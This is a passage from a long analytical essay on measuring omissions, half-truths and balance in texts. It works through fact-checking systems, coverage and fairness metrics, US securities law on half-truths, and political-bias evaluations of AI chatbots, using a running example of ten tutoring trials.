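Jafari and colleagues first tested six language models with all facts weighted equally. They conclude that current models do substantially better on precision than on recall, but their table only partly supports this. On LongFact, a set of questions on many topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, for example, had 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision. The paper's text also gives GPT-4o mini an F1 of 44.4% on LongFact, while the table gives 36.8%. The table is probably right, since 44.4% is the recall it lists for Gemini.

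Another reason the figures for biographies look low is that Jafari and colleagues checked claims only against the passages their system retrieved, and the reference sets averaged just 11.4 facts per person. Precision was between 6.3% and 14.1%, whereas ChatGPT had scored 58.3% in Min and colleagues' original tests with the same 183 people. Many of the unsupported claims were probably true but missing from the passages. If so, the reference sets presumably also left out plenty of facts that a good biography should include, which makes the recall figures, from 3.0% to 10.9%, hard to interpret too.

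They then used the importance ratings to measure recall for the top fact alone, the top five facts and the full reference set. Models were fairly good at covering a few highly important facts, but less reliable at covering everything relevant. Salience better predicted the first fact a model would include, while relevance mattered more for the longer lists. This is only partly reassuring about omissions, because counterevidence may be highly relevant but little known.

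These models are now well behind the best available. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on GAMUT, a set of 1,813 everyday questions about photographs. Each question comes with a list of facts in three tiers of importance, which count for 60%, 30% and 10% of the score. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. Its answers missed 29.2% of the listed facts and contradicted 4.1%, so omissions were much more common than errors.

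GAMUT also allows for interchangeable facts. An item might be "mention at least two of the following" dishes, since a good answer needn't name them all. This would work badly for the seven unsuccessful trials, because a text could mention two of them and still leave readers at 4 to 1 in favour of the programme. Another kind of item covers a pattern across many facts, such as "states that most of the trials found no gains". The slanted text would fail this item, and a short text could satisfy it in one sentence. But someone has to look at all ten trials before writing it.

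### Where has the broad judgment gone?

Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues designed GAMUT so that its judge answers one narrow question at a time. Asking the judge to weigh coverage, importance and order together, they write, "would reintroduce the holistic judgment we set out to avoid". Instead, people and language models do the weighing earlier, when they write the list. Annotators from a general pool couldn't improve on the models' drafts, so a small in-house team revised them.

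Choosing the sources involves part of the broad judgment about completeness. Dejl and colleagues assume that the background texts contain all the key information, which amounts to claiming that the sources are adequate. In a test with 500 questions from an internet forum, they used three web pages per question as background, and the models wrote their answers from the same three pages. The scores measure how much of those pages the answers kept, but not whether three pages were enough. If the sources are unreliable, a text can also lose marks for leaving out something false.

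References written by experts aren't necessarily safer. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Notes averaged 10.7 discrepancies in one collection, where missing facts were the most common kind, and 7.1 in the other. Lists built directly from transcripts did much better. In a test on consultations the researchers had written themselves, automatic extraction recovered 646 of the 650 facts on the human writers' lists. A nearly complete list therefore seems achievable when the source is a single short document.

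The relevance threshold involves judgment too. Dejl and colleagues discard facts rated below 3.5 out of 5, where a 3 means that a fact could go in a longer answer but isn't needed in a concise one. A judge who saw the low attendance in the seven unsuccessful trials as an isolated fact might well give it a 3, and a text could then omit it without losing marks. Dejl and colleagues intend users to set the threshold to suit their needs, which is sensible, but two careful users can then get different scores for the same text.

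The score also depends on how a method divides up facts. In the forum test, one model's answers averaged 0.71 when scored by question answering and 0.83 when scored by the end-to-end prompt, probably because the questions covered smaller details.

The importance ratings still require a judgment about which omissions are major. In Jafari and colleagues' instructions, a fact gets the top salience rating if "leaving it out would seriously harm the answer". This is close to asking, for each fact, whether omitting it would be a major omission. Rating facts one at a time could again miss omissions that are major only in combination. The judge sees the other facts on the list while rating, so it could notice such a group, but only by considering the list as a whole.

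People and models also disagree about what matters. In DeLucia and colleagues' study, when a clinician and a model both called an answer incomplete, they fully agreed on the reasons only 24.6% of the time. For one answer, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could fall on a pregnant patient's abdomen, while the model wanted a list of conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that would make exercise unsafe.

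*OmitEHR* (Lin, 2026) estimates importance from past practice instead of asking a judge. The system learns which sentences in patients' records clinicians included in their summaries before language models were common, and flags similar sentences that a new summary leaves out. It predicted clinicians' choices better than a language model judge did, and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary. But a system trained this way will also learn the clinicians' habits. If past reviews of tutoring programmes rarely mentioned unpublished trials, a similar system would learn to treat such trials as unimportant.

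Moving the judgment into the list still has advantages. A list, like a verdict on a search method, can be reused for many texts, and the later checks are fairly consistent. When Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues replaced their Gemini judge with Claude, the ranking of the 14 models stayed the same and no score changed by more than 1.8 percentage points. Someone checking a single text gains much less, because they may have to spend hours reading the sources to write a list they will use once.

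The score should come with its reference set. For the tutoring text, the result could be written as "The text reports three of the six trials found in a search of these two databases, and omits the three that showed no gains." Another person can check each part of that sentence. "Recall: 50%" describes the same result but gives readers very little information about the text.

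## Can the check be limited to omissions that make a stated claim misleading?

To write a reference set, somebody has to decide everything a good text would contain. A checker can avoid much of that work by starting from a statement already in the text and asking whether the text omits any fact that would defeat readers' interpretation of the statement. An omitted fact *defeats* an interpretation if people who learned the fact would no longer have good reason to accept the interpretation. An accurate statement with such an omission is a half-truth.

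Suppose a leaflet says that the tutoring programme costs £200 per pupil. Readers will take this to be the full price, but schools also have to buy a software licence for £150 per pupil. Leaving out the licence fee makes the claim misleading, and a checker can find the fee by looking only at what schools pay. The checker can ignore the ten trials, because their results don't affect the price.

Now suppose the leaflet adds that three trials found gains. Most readers will conclude that the programme works, so the checker must expand the domain to include any other trials and how the researchers ran them. The domain still excludes the price and much else that a full account would cover. The claim to check is the earlier one about sets of omissions, limited to facts that bear on what readers conclude.

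The checker still has to identify that conclusion, decide what counts as "major" and search for the relevant facts. Limiting the check doesn't make it any easier to find an eleventh trial that nobody has heard of.

As with claim expansion, the checker has to read the three claims about trials together. Testing them one at a time could reveal a data-entry error in one of those trials, but would never reveal the seven unsuccessful trials.

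### Working back from the implied message

Tang, Wang and Tung (2025), in *The Missing Parts*, built TRACER, a system that looks for half-truths in political claims. In one of their examples, a politician says that unemployment has fallen to its lowest level in half a century and that this shows the government's policies are working. The unemployment figure is correct, but most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work, and the figure no longer included many people who had given up looking for a job.

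TRACER runs after an ordinary fact-checking system has reached a verdict:

1. A small language model compares the claim with each sentence of evidence. It labels the sentence *presented* if the claim states or clearly implies it, and *hidden* otherwise.
2. A larger model writes down the claim's *intent*, meaning the conclusion that the claim encourages people to draw.
3. A model lists assumptions that this conclusion depends on. For the unemployment claim, one might be that the new jobs are secure.
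4. For each assumption, a model judges whether the conclusion would become less likely if the assumption were false. If so, TRACER looks for hidden sentences that support or contradict the assumption, and treats them as *critical hidden evidence*.
5. If TRACER finds no critical hidden evidence, the original verdict stands. Otherwise, a model reconsiders the verdict and can change True to Half-True or False.

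The politician also didn't mention that job growth was strong in hotels and shops. That fact is hidden but not critical, because it doesn't undermine the conclusion.

A checker can't ask whether every known fact might matter, so it is sensible to limit the search by working back from the conclusion and asking what would have to be true for it to hold. "The programme works", for instance, rests on the assumption that whoever marked the tests had no stake in the results. A checker who tested that assumption would ask who did the marking and find that it was the firm that owned the programme. Judges who each read a different document would have missed this connection.

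Another assumption is that most trials of the programme found gains. TRACER might have trouble with this one because it matches evidence to assumptions one sentence at a time, and "this trial found no gain" doesn't contradict "most trials found gains". Seven such sentences together do, but TRACER could overlook them unless a sentence in the evidence gave the total.

The verdict also depends heavily on the message TRACER infers. One claim in the test data was "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." The figures supported it, and the ordinary system labelled it True. TRACER inferred that the speaker was blaming Obama's policies, found evidence that electricity prices had risen faster under George W. Bush, and changed the verdict to Half-True. But if the speaker only meant that families were paying more, the comparison with Bush is irrelevant. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that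 a claim can be vague or carry several messages.

### How well does TRACER find half-truths?

Tang and colleagues tested TRACER on PolitiFact-Hidden, a set of 14,994 claims they collected from the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. They merged PolitiFact's six ratings into three. "True" stayed the same, "Mostly True" and "Half True" became Half-True, and "Mostly False", "False" and "Pants on Fire" became False. The merged labels don't show how serious an omission is, because a mostly true claim that needs a little context gets the same label as a claim that is thoroughly one-sided.

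Of the 2,000 claims in the test set, 93 are True, 406 are Half-True and 1,501 are False. The researchers added TRACER to two existing systems. One, HiSS, splits a claim into smaller claims and checks them in turn, and the other prompts a language model to reason step by step. In the table, precision is the share of Half-True verdicts that were correct, recall is the share of half-true claims the system found, and F1 combines the two.

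| System | Half-True precision | Half-True recall | Half-True F1 | Accuracy on all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 53.7 | 37.9 | 44.4 | 78.3 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3 | 66.8 | 60.5 | 81.9 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 45.0 | 63.8 | 52.8 | 76.3 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 48.5 | 79.3 | 60.2 | 78.5 |

Adding TRACER to HiSS raised F1 on half-truths from 44.4 to 60.5. HiSS alone found about 154 of the 406 half-truths, and with TRACER it found about 271. But the number of other claims wrongly labelled Half-True also rose, from about 133 to about 219, so roughly 45% of the Half-True verdicts were still wrong. The overall accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a system that called every claim False would score 75%.

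Tang and colleagues also added TRACER's parts to HiSS one at a time. Inferring the message raised F1 on half-truths from 44.4 to 50.9, and splitting the message into assumptions raised it to 61.2. Testing which assumptions mattered lowered it to 60.5, but raised the average F1 across all three labels from 61.7 to 65.7 by removing false alarms. Most of the gain on half-truths came from the splitting step, which suggests that decomposition can help with omissions once a checker knows what readers are likely to conclude.

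None of this tests whether TRACER can find missing evidence, because journalists had already found it. The evidence for each claim came from PolitiFact's article about it. Tang and colleagues removed the paragraphs that explained the verdict, but a journalist had still chosen the remaining facts for their relevance to the claim. The verdict paragraphs also helped produce the examples from which the model learned to infer messages.

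TRACER therefore relies on PolitiFact for the adequacy claim. Most texts, including the tutoring leaflet, have no such fact-checking article, so a checker would have to do the journalist's work first.

### Can a system do the searching itself?

For some texts, it is obvious where to search for omissions. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) looks for misleading omissions in news previews, which consist of a headline and a picture linked to an article. A model writes down what a reader would understand from the preview alone and from the full article, then judges whether the difference changes the apparent nature or implications of the event. Only the article has to be searched, but this means a preview that faithfully summarises a one-sided article will pass.

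OmiGraph, from *Reasoning About the Unsaid* by Wang, Wang and colleagues, has a wider domain. It is designed to collect news stories from the days before an article appeared, for example the previous three, and keep those most similar to the article. A language model then compares sentences from the article with sentences from the other stories, and describes any omission and its likely purpose, such as "to downplay the political motivations behind actions". OmiGraph combines these descriptions with the output of an ordinary misinformation detector to classify the article as real or fake.

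Adding OmiGraph to a simple detector raised its average F1 from 0.711 to 0.753 on English posts and from 0.785 to 0.841 on Chinese ones. These scores measure how well the detector spots fake news, not how well it identifies misleading omissions. Wang and colleagues also had a language model invent the omitted information instead of taking it from real news. On the English data, this gave an F1 of 0.734, or 0.742 when the model had a list of common kinds of omission to follow. More than half of the improvement on English posts remained when the system used no other news, so the improvement is weak evidence that OmiGraph finds real omissions.

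OmiGraph's worked example doesn't settle the question either. The article claimed that Chicago officials had adopted a policy of protecting "criminal aliens who prey on their residents". OmiGraph flagged the omission of the city's plan to sue the Trump administration over a funding threat, and of the mayor's statement that the police would not become "political pawns". Both are useful background, but the article's description of the policy is the more obvious problem. A window of a few days would also be far too short for the tutoring leaflet, since the unsuccessful trials could be years old.

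### Is it easier to infer the reading or find the omission?

A study from August 2026 measures these two abilities separately. Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, defines a message as misleading to the extent that the interpretation it encourages differs from the one the evidence supports. In Yi's opening example, a post gives accurate poverty figures for the Trump and Biden presidencies. It encourages readers to think that Trump's policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it, but omits the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that also affected the figures.

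Yi collected 2,216 messages that fact-checkers had examined. The dataset records each message's likely interpretation, the interpretation the evidence supports, and the main way the message misleads. Among messages with an identified problem, the main problem was omission or selective presentation in 17.6% and unsupported inference in 24.8%. The two can be hard to tell apart. For example, leaving out the pandemic helps make the conclusion about Trump and Biden seem justified.

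Five language models then received each message with a short description of its context, but no evidence. Between 84% and 97% of the interpretations they wrote fully matched the reference interpretation in meaning. The models were much worse at recognising that omission was the main problem, with F1 scores from 0.09 to 0.46. This is unsurprising, because the omitted facts were in the evidence they didn't receive. Inferring the interpretation seems to be the easier part, and a checker could use that interpretation to decide what to search for.

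The high scores for interpretation need some qualification. In one example, the message said that credit card debt had passed $1 trillion, and the description added that the governor who posted it was criticising Biden's economic policies, which gave the model much of the answer. The reference interpretations were also labels that a language model proposed and people verified, so they don't show what a sample of ordinary readers concluded. One of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol, had extracted the evidence used for those labels.

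The test is also a weak measure of false alarms, because only 63 of the messages, fewer than 3%, were not misleading. The models were poor at recognising those. A checker that flags nearly every message as misleading would do well on this dataset but badly on ordinary writing.

### What does a rule against half-truths let through?

American securities law has a rule much like the narrower check. Rule 10b-5(b) of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) prohibits false statements about important facts when people buy or sell securities. It also prohibits leaving out an important fact if the omission makes "statements made" misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the second prohibition applies when an omission does not make any of the company's statements misleading.

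A subsidiary of Macquarie stored a fuel oil that typically contained about 3% sulphur. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a regulation limiting sulphur in shipping fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the regulation in its public offering documents. In 2018, it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell by 41%. Moab, an investment firm, sued, arguing that an SEC regulation called Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose known trends that were likely to affect its income.

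The Court unanimously held that violating Item 303 was not enough for a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5(b). The investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The syllabus, an official summary of the decision, describes half-truths as "representations that state the truth only so far as it goes". In a pure omission, the speaker "says nothing, in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence", according to the opinion, as quoted in Cleary Gottlieb's *Supreme Court Rejects Private Cause of Action for "Pure Omissions" Under Section 10(b)*.

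Moab and the US government had argued that reasonable investors know companies must report such trends, so no plaintiff should need to point to a particular statement. Their argument resembles Grice's account of what readers infer from silence. The Court replied that the argument would remove the words "statements made" from the rule. But the Court was interpreting one rule about fraud, and a checker who wants to know what readers believe doesn't have to adopt the same limit.

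A rule like this can let important omissions through. If the tutoring leaflet mentions the three successful trials, leaving out the seven unsuccessful ones makes that statement misleading. But if it only gives the price and describes the lessons, it makes no claim about whether the programme works. Leaving out all ten trials is then a pure omission, so the leaflet passes, although the trials are probably what a school most needs to know about.

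The narrower check can remove readers' false confidence without giving them the evidence, because the publisher can also correct the half-truth by deleting the sentence about the three trials instead of adding the other seven. In the earlier odds calculation, readers of the original leaflet put the odds that the programme works at 64 to 1. The deletion returns the odds to 1 to 1, but readers who knew about all ten trials would put them at 1 to 256.

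A check limited to misleading omissions works better on answers to direct questions, because readers can infer something from what such an answer leaves out. If a school asks a chatbot whether a programme works, an answer that only describes the lessons would fail the check. Even then, the check covers only what bears on the question, and it can't detect unfair emphasis.

US law supplements the half-truth rule with duties to disclose certain information. The SEC can still take action against companies that break Item 303, and Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, the document a company files before selling securities. These duties are closer to a reference set, because the rules specify in advance what the document must contain. A checker could similarly test every statement for half-truths and also check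 the text against a short list of facts that its type must always include.

Courts have an advantage over someone checking a new text because investors usually know what the company left out by the time they sue. The court has to decide only whether that omission made a statement misleading, and nobody has to prove that the company omitted nothing else.

### When can a computer find the omission?

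A computer can do most of the search when a claim comes from a known table of data. *Toward Computational Fact-Checking* (Wu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) treats such a claim as a database query with settings that a checker can change. If other reasonable settings give a much weaker result, the claim may be cherry-picked.

One of their examples is Rudy Giuliani's claim that adoptions in New York City "went up 65 to 70 percent" when he was mayor, from 1994 to 2001. The figure is correct if you compare 1990–1995 with 1996–2001. But adoptions rose by only 17% from the start of his time in office to the end, and they fell by 1% from his first four-year term to his second. According to PolitiFact, adoptions rose until 1997 and then declined.

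Giuliani had a reason to compare the six years before January 1996 with the six years after, because a new city agency began work that month. PolitiFact also notes that averaging over several years reduces the effect of unusual ones. So changing the dates shows that the claim depends on them, but not that he chose them to deceive.

To see how the method works, suppose a school introduced tutoring at the start of 2019. The numbers of pupils who passed a test each year from 2015 to 2022 were 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 76, 74 and 70. The school claims that passes rose by 36% after tutoring began, because 300 pupils passed in the last four years and 220 in the four years before that. Other comparisons from the same table look less favourable:

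| Periods compared | Number of passes | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–18 and 2019–22 (the school's claim) | 220 and 300 | +36% |
| 2017–18 and 2019–20 | 130 and 156 | +20% |
| 2018 and 2022 | 70 and 70 | 0% |
| 2019–20 and 2021–22 | 156 and 144 | −8% |
| 2019 and 2022 | 80 and 70 | −13% |

Before the tutoring began, passes were already rising by ten a year, and they started to fall a year after it began. The school's figure is accurate, but the table gives little evidence that tutoring raised the number of passes.

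The checker can list every alternative because the table is fixed and the form of the query determines which alternatives exist. *Query Perturbation Analysis*, by Yang, Agarwal and colleagues, defines the method as changing a query's settings while the database stays the same. With eight years of data, there are 84 ways to compare two periods of equal length, counting periods that overlap, and a computer can try them all. The number grows quickly, to nearly 80 million for the 782 months of unemployment data that Wu and colleagues used. They therefore developed faster methods that examine the most reasonable comparisons first or find the weakest result without trying every one.

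A critic could also cherry-pick, for example by quoting only the 13% fall. The school would reasonably reply that 2019 is a poor starting point because tutoring had already begun. Wu and colleagues therefore give each comparison a *sensibility* score, based on how natural the periods are and how close they are to those in the original claim. For Giuliani, they favoured four- and eight-year periods because a mayor's term lasts four years. The highest-ranked counterargument was the comparison of his two terms. People still have to choose the scoring rules, but they can publish them and apply them equally to everyone's claims.

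Wu and colleagues also combine the results into one measure of *robustness*:

$$\text{robustness} = \exp\left(-\sum_{p} w_p \cdot \min\left(0,\ \frac{r_p}{r_0} - 1\right)^2\right)$$

Here *r*<sub>0</sub> is the ratio in the original claim, *r<sub>p</sub>* is the ratio under an alternative comparison *p*, and *w<sub>p</sub>* is that comparison's sensibility, with weights that add up to 1. A score of 1 means that no alternative weakens the claim. If the four alternatives in the table are equally sensible and are the only ones considered, the school's claim gets a reassuring-looking 0.92, even though the increase disappears or reverses in three of the four comparisons. The score may be useful for ranking claims, but readers can learn much more from the comparisons themselves.

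The method can also vary the group instead of the dates. A 2010 television advertisement said that Jim Marshall, a Democratic congressman, had voted the same way as Republican leaders 65% of the time. The figure was correct for votes with the Republican leader John Boehner that year, but since 2007 it was only 56%. Even Jim Clyburn, a member of the Democratic leadership, had voted with Boehner 44% of the time. Without Clyburn's figure, readers might not realise that many votes in Congress are uncontroversial. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines* (2020), which cites Wu and colleagues, examines claims of a rise or fall that depend on the chosen points.

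These methods can find only what is in the data. If the school switched to an easier test in 2019, none of the 84 comparisons would reveal it, because the table records how many pupils passed but not which test they took.

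## Can balance and emphasis be measured?

Most texts aren't based on a table of data that a computer can search for fairer comparisons. To measure balance or emphasis, a checker has to choose a target to compare the text with, and reasonable people can choose different targets.

### How much space does each side deserve?

A 100-word text could mention all ten tutoring trials but spend 90 words on the three that found gains. The other ten words could be "Seven other trials of the same programme found no gains." This text leaves out no result, so any complaint has to be about its emphasis.

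The simplest target is equal space, with 50 words for each side. An editor can apply it without deciding who is right, which is useful in an election debate or a dispute about values. But someone still has to decide how many sides there are. If the programme's supporters split into two camps with slightly different views, equal space for every camp would give supporters two-thirds of the text.

On factual questions, equal space can also produce *false balance*, where a text makes lopsided evidence look evenly divided. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied how four leading US newspapers covered global warming between 1988 and 2002. A little over half of the sampled articles gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone explained it, although climate scientists had largely agreed on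 the first. An article could quote both sides accurately and still leave readers thinking that the experts were split.

Giving space in proportion to the evidence avoids this. If the ten trials are equally good, the gains should get 30 words and the other results 70. But someone has to assess the evidence first, since a simple count would give a pilot study of eight pupils the same weight as a trial of 800. Even then, the right proportion isn't obvious. The programme has about a 0.4% probability of working by the earlier odds calculation, so a writer who divided the space by probability would give the case for it less than half a word. Most readers would want more than that, if only to learn why three trials found gains.

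Wikipedia uses a third target, which is to give each view space in proportion to its support among reliable sources. Its policy on a neutral point of view tells editors to represent the significant published views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Johnson, Liou and colleagues (2025), in *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia*, explain that the policy has two parts, a neutral tone and *due weight*, which means covering each view according to its prominence in those sources. Due weight isn't equal weight, so the article about the Earth gives no prominence to the belief that it is flat, although that belief can have its own article.

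This target suits volunteers who can't assess the evidence themselves, and it gives them something definite to argue about. But an article can inherit the gaps in its sources. Suppose eight of ten reliable articles about the tutoring programme conclude that it works, because their writers knew only about the published trials. The same 100-word text then looks quite different under each target:

| Target | Words the gains should get | Words in the wrong place |
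|---|---|---|
| Equal space | 50 | 40 |
| In proportion to the trials | 30 | 60 |
| In proportion to the sources | 80 | 10 |

Wikipedia has no fixed list of acceptable sources, and standards vary by subject and language, so two editors who follow the policy can also arrive at different figures. Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) note in *REFER* that people who summarise opinions often lack accurate information about how common each opinion is.

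### What could the writer have included?

Selection is harder to measure than word counts because the published text doesn't show what was left out. Suppose a newspaper runs seven stories about tutoring programmes that failed and three about programmes that worked. If it knew of 70 failures and 30 successes, it reported 10% of each and showed no preference. If it knew of 10 failures and 100 successes, it reported 70% of the failures and 3% of the successes.

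Researchers can count the stories that ran, but they usually have no record of the stories that could have run. Tim Groeling, who studies political communication, calls this the problem of the *unobserved population*. In a 2008 study, he avoided this problem by using approval polls that American television networks had commissioned themselves, which showed what each network could have reported. ABC, CBS and NBC tended to favour results that were good for Bill Clinton and bad for George W. Bush, and Fox News showed the opposite pattern.

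Few subjects have such a convenient list. Johnson and colleagues similarly warn that any finding of bias in Wikipedia depends on comparing an article with some other representation of the subject, and they advise researchers to choose that baseline carefully and be open about its shortcomings. For the tutoring text, the baseline is the set of ten trials. A measure without a baseline can still detect some kinds of unfairness, but it can't show whether a selection of trials is representative.

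### Do opposite requests get similar answers?

One way to measure balance without a baseline is to compare a model's own responses with each other. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, did this in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing positions, such as a persuasive essay for the Democratic healthcare policy and another for the Republican one.

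A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded both answers for *even-handedness*, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader separately recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

In Anthropic's comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Companies have since replaced most of these models. The comparison was also flawed at the time, because Anthropic tested some models with their makers' standing instructions and others without, although it had found that such instructions can noticeably affect the results.

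Using a Claude model to grade Claude also invites suspicion, so Anthropic repeated part of the grading with OpenAI's GPT-5. The two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. Some of the disagreements were systematic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer only said that the issue was complex and people had different perspectives, while Claude marked such pairs down. The gap was largest for Llama 4, the worst-scoring model, so its score depended most on the grader's standard for even-handedness.

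A paired test can establish that a model treats mirrored requests alike, which someone who sees only one of the answers can't check. It doesn't establish that either answer represents the evidence fairly. Suppose one person asks a chatbot to argue that the tutoring programme works, and another asks it to argue the opposite. If each essay cites three trials with equal confidence, the pair passes, even though seven trials support one side and only three support the other. The pair might also pass if the evidence in both essays were invented but equally convincing.

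The test could even penalise accuracy, because the grader looks for similar strength in both essays, and an honest essay against the programme would have stronger evidence than an honest essay for it. This matters less for questions that depend mainly on values, where the two sides can't be compared by counting trials. In its guidelines, Anthropic asks Claude to give several perspectives "where there is a lack of empirical or moral consensus", so somebody first has to decide whether there is a consensus. The paired test relies on whoever writes the prompts to make that decision.

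OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that grades answers one at a time. It has about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from neutral to emotionally charged liberal and conservative. GPT-5 thinking, one of OpenAI's own models, graded each answer for five kinds of bias and gave an overall score from 0 to 1, where lower is better. Only one of the five, *asymmetric coverage*, is about balance. An answer shows this bias if it emphasises one perspective or omits others "in domains where multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", unless the user asked for one side. The other four concern how the model treats the user, whether it voices opinions of its own and whether it refuses to answer.

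The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier ones. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common problems, and strongly charged liberal prompts skewed answers more than charged conservative ones did. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate what it wanted scored above zero, which suggests that the standard is either very strict or a little unclear.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. We can't infer much about political answers from this estimate, because the denominator includes nonpolitical responses, such as recipes and code. The test also excludes web searches, so it can't show whether a model asked if tutoring works would find the seven unsuccessful trials. The grader still has to make a broad judgment about which viewpoints are legitimate and whether any are missing, although the reference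 answers give it some guidance.

### Does the answer mention both sides?

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler measure in *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and "deep research" systems, which search the web over many steps and write long reports. They asked 168 questions about contested issues, many of them leading, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model split each answer into statements and labelled each one as for, against or neutral towards the position the question implied. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for that position and one against.

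By this measure, the deep research modes gave one-sided answers to most of the questions when the researchers tested them in August 2025: 54.7% for GPT-5, 63.1% for both YouChat and Perplexity, 80.1% for Gemini and 94.8% for Copilot. Copilot never combined a one-sided answer with the highest level of confidence, whereas GPT-5 did so for 15.2% of the questions. An answer can therefore be cautious in tone and still leave out the other side.

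The measure is appealing because each judgment is small and needs no list of evidence. The tutoring text that gives only the three gains fails, as it should. But the text that spends 90 of its 100 words on the gains passes, and so would a text with 99 statements in favour and one against. An answer that included one sentence supporting a flat Earth would also pass, and one that described only a round Earth would fail. The measure therefore makes sense only for questions that are really in dispute.

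Longer answers also have more chances to pass. GPT-5's research reports averaged about 142 statements and Gemini's about 24. If every statement independently had a 1% chance of opposing the question's premise, about 76% of 142-statement answers would contain at least one opposing statement, compared with 21% of 24-statement answers. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Perplexity's ordinary search mode wrote the longest answers of the three search engines tested and was still one-sided more than 83% of the time.

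Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also describe GPT-5's research mode giving one-sided answers both to a question framed in favour of a position and to the question framed against it. The pair could do well on Anthropic's main measure, which checks whether the model treats both requests alike, but both answers fail DeepTRACE, which requires balance within each answer. The difference matters because a reader who asks one question sees only one answer. Anthropic's separate figures also show that individual answers often leave out opposing views. Its best model on that measure, Claude Opus 4.1, acknowledged them in only 46% of responses.

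### How much of each group does a summary cover?

Researchers who study summaries have an easier task because the source documents already provide a baseline. They usually label each document by group, such as positive or negative reviews, and check whether the summary represents the groups fairly.

An older measure requires each view to get the same share of a summary's sentences as it has of the documents. Li, Zhang and colleagues object in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization* (2024) that this rewards repetition. If seven of ten reports found no gains from tutoring, one sentence can cover all seven, so a summary that gave them seven-tenths of its sentences would have to repeat itself or add padding.

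Their alternative, *Equal Coverage*, asks how much of the summary each document supports. Software splits the summary into simple statements, and a model trained to judge whether one text follows from another compares every statement with every document. The score is:

$$EC = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left|\,p_k - p\,\right|$$

Here *K* is the number of groups, *p<sub>k</sub>* is the average share of the statements that a document in group *k* supports, and *p* is the average over all documents. A score of 0 means the groups get equal coverage.

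In the 100-word tutoring text, suppose the 90 words about the gains contain nine statements, three from each successful trial, and the last sentence is the tenth statement. Each report of a gain supports three statements out of ten. If the judge accepts that each of the other reports supports the last statement, each of them supports one in ten. The average over the ten reports is 0.16, so the score is (0.14 + 0.06)/2, or 0.10. The table compares this text with two others:

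| Text | DeepTRACE | Distance from a 30/70 split of words | Equal Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine statements about the three gains only | One-sided | 70 points | 0.17 |
| The same, plus one sentence on the other seven | Passes | 60 points | 0.10 |
| "Some trials found gains. Others found none." | Passes | 27 points | 0 |

Equal Coverage detects the poor emphasis that DeepTRACE misses. But it gives a perfect score to a text that obscures the most important fact, that unsuccessful trials outnumber successful ones seven to three. Readers could easily conclude that the evidence is evenly split. "Seven of the ten trials found no gains" would be far more useful, but no single trial report supports that statement, so a strict judge would count it as covering none of the trials.

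Li and colleagues ran a small test of Equal Coverage against human judgment. They picked 25 summaries of product reviews on which Equal Coverage and the older measure gave different results, and three people rated each summary as fair or as leaning one way. The ratings matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and the older measure in eight.

They also proposed *Coverage Parity*, which measures whether a system leans the same way across many summaries. A system that favours positive reviews in half its summaries and negative ones in the other half can pass, even though every summary is slanted. Most of the 13 language models they tested over-represented negative product reviews. All 13 favoured left-leaning tweets, but most favoured right-leaning news articles. The fairest model was Gemma 2 27B by Equal Coverage but Llama 2 70B by Coverage Parity.

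In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) scored the same summaries on five measures, two of which set competing targets. They had 13 models summarise sets of news articles, each set about one event, with each article labelled left, centre or right according to its publisher. One of the competing measures was whether the summary gave the three positions equal shares, and the other was whether it kept the proportions of the original articles. A summary can fully satisfy both only if the originals are evenly divided. The remaining three measures were neutral wording, how many of the people and organisations in the articles appear in the summary, and whether the summary keeps the articles' attitude towards them. None of the three families of models did well on all five.

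These scores also depend on automatic classifiers. A publisher's label may not fit a particular article, and the software has to estimate the political leaning of a summary that may not have one.

### Can a model recognise biased writing?

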